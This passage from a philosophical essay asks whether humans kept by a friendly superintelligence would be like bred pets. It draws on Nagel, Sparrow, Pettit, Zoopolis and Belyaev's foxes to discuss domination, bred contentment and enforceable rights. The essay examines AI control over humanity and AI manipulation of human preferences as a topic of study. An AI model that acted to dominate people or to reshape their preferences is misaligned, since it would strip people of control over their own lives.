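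Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and guessed that plenty of others had the same "cosmic authority problem". Luck's reply works against anyone who would welcome God but reject a friendly AI purely because of its power. But this God is good by definition and no AI is, so people would need independent reasons to trust a machine as completely as a contented believer trusts God. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call Luck's approach "highly problematic" if we understand how such an AI works, and worse if we don't. Luck himself is not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power. His reply weakens the claim that domination is always bad enough to rule out a future, but leaves Sparrow's practical warning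 largely intact.

### Contentment that a keeper has bred

If a keeper has bred people to enjoy being kept, asking them whether they are happy works much less well than it does in ordinary life, where it is one of the better ways to find out how someone is doing.

Suppose that, before any selection, 80% of people with good lives say they are content, and 20% of people with bad lives do. A person is then four times as likely to say she is content if her life is good as if it is bad, so her answer is useful evidence. Now suppose a keeper has bred people for contentment until the figures are 98% and 95%. The ratio falls to about 1.03, and her answer is almost no evidence of whether her life is good. Similarly, a fox from Belyaev's friendliest class whines for human attention whether its cage is clean or filthy, so its friendliness is poor evidence that it is kept well.

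The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* raises the worry that people bred for docility might be unable to question their situation. Pettit's account allows for this, since he thinks people can be dominated without knowing or minding it. Breeding may not be necessary for this. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) counts manipulating humans' preferences as "domesticating" them, and proposes that a superintelligence should be able to recognise this as an ethical risk and avoid it.

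The first of two good replies is that if welfare is just feeling content, then contentment makes a life good even when it has been bred into someone, and a keeper who breeds for it is doing people a favour. Anyone who finds this repellent has to think that welfare includes something else, such as health or control over one's life. Many people would say that a bulldog's welfare includes more than contentment, since it may be perfectly cheerful while struggling to breathe.

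The other reply is that natural selection shaped our preferences too, and it can produce preferences that don't match what is good for us. Perhaps we dislike taking orders only because ancestors who put up with it had fewer children. In that case, our horror at becoming pets is also weak evidence that a kept life would be bad.

But people can at least check their preferences against experience. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, had worked under several men and called William Freeland the best master he ever had, "till I became my own master". Yet he made his first plan to escape while working on Freeland's farm. His testimony is worth more than that of someone who has known only one kind of life. To learn whether kept people were well off, an outsider could look at their health, offer some of them a different life and see whether those who tried it wanted to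 return. People would have reason to suspect a keeper that refused to allow this. Even this test would fail after enough selection, because a pug left in the woods might also return to its owner, and rightly, since it could not survive there.

### Pets with a vote

*Zoopolis* (2011), by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, proposes that dogs and other domesticated animals should be citizens. It argues that people brought these animals into human society and bred them to depend on it, and so owe them membership, including protection, medical care, a share of public space and a say in the rules they live under. Dogs can have that say through people who know them well enough to work out what they want and represent them, as people with severe cognitive disabilities do. Healey and Pepper disagree, and think we have a strong moral reason to abolish pet-keeping.

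A kept humanity would be much easier to include than dogs, since people could sit on committees and explain what they wanted changed. But another status might suit people better than membership. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to their own territory, free from human management. People who had governed themselves for thousands of years and had not been bred for dependence could reasonably ask for the same.

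If the AI could withdraw either status whenever it liked, Sparrow would say that people were still kept, because they would hold their seats on the committee only as long as the AI allowed. If people could enforce their rights against the AI, it would no longer be in control, and the dog comparison would not apply.

Dogs in Britain already live in a situation between these. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which Healey and Pepper discuss, makes it a crime for owners not to take reasonable steps to meet their animals' needs. A dog can't enforce the Act, but other people can, which gives the dog some protection from its owner. If there were many AI systems, they might restrain one another in a similar way. Pettit allows that social norms and the fear of disgrace can sometimes stop the powerful from using their power, even without a law. People might then be fairly secure against any single AI,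 but they would not be secure against all of them together, just as no dog could stop Parliament from repealing the Act.
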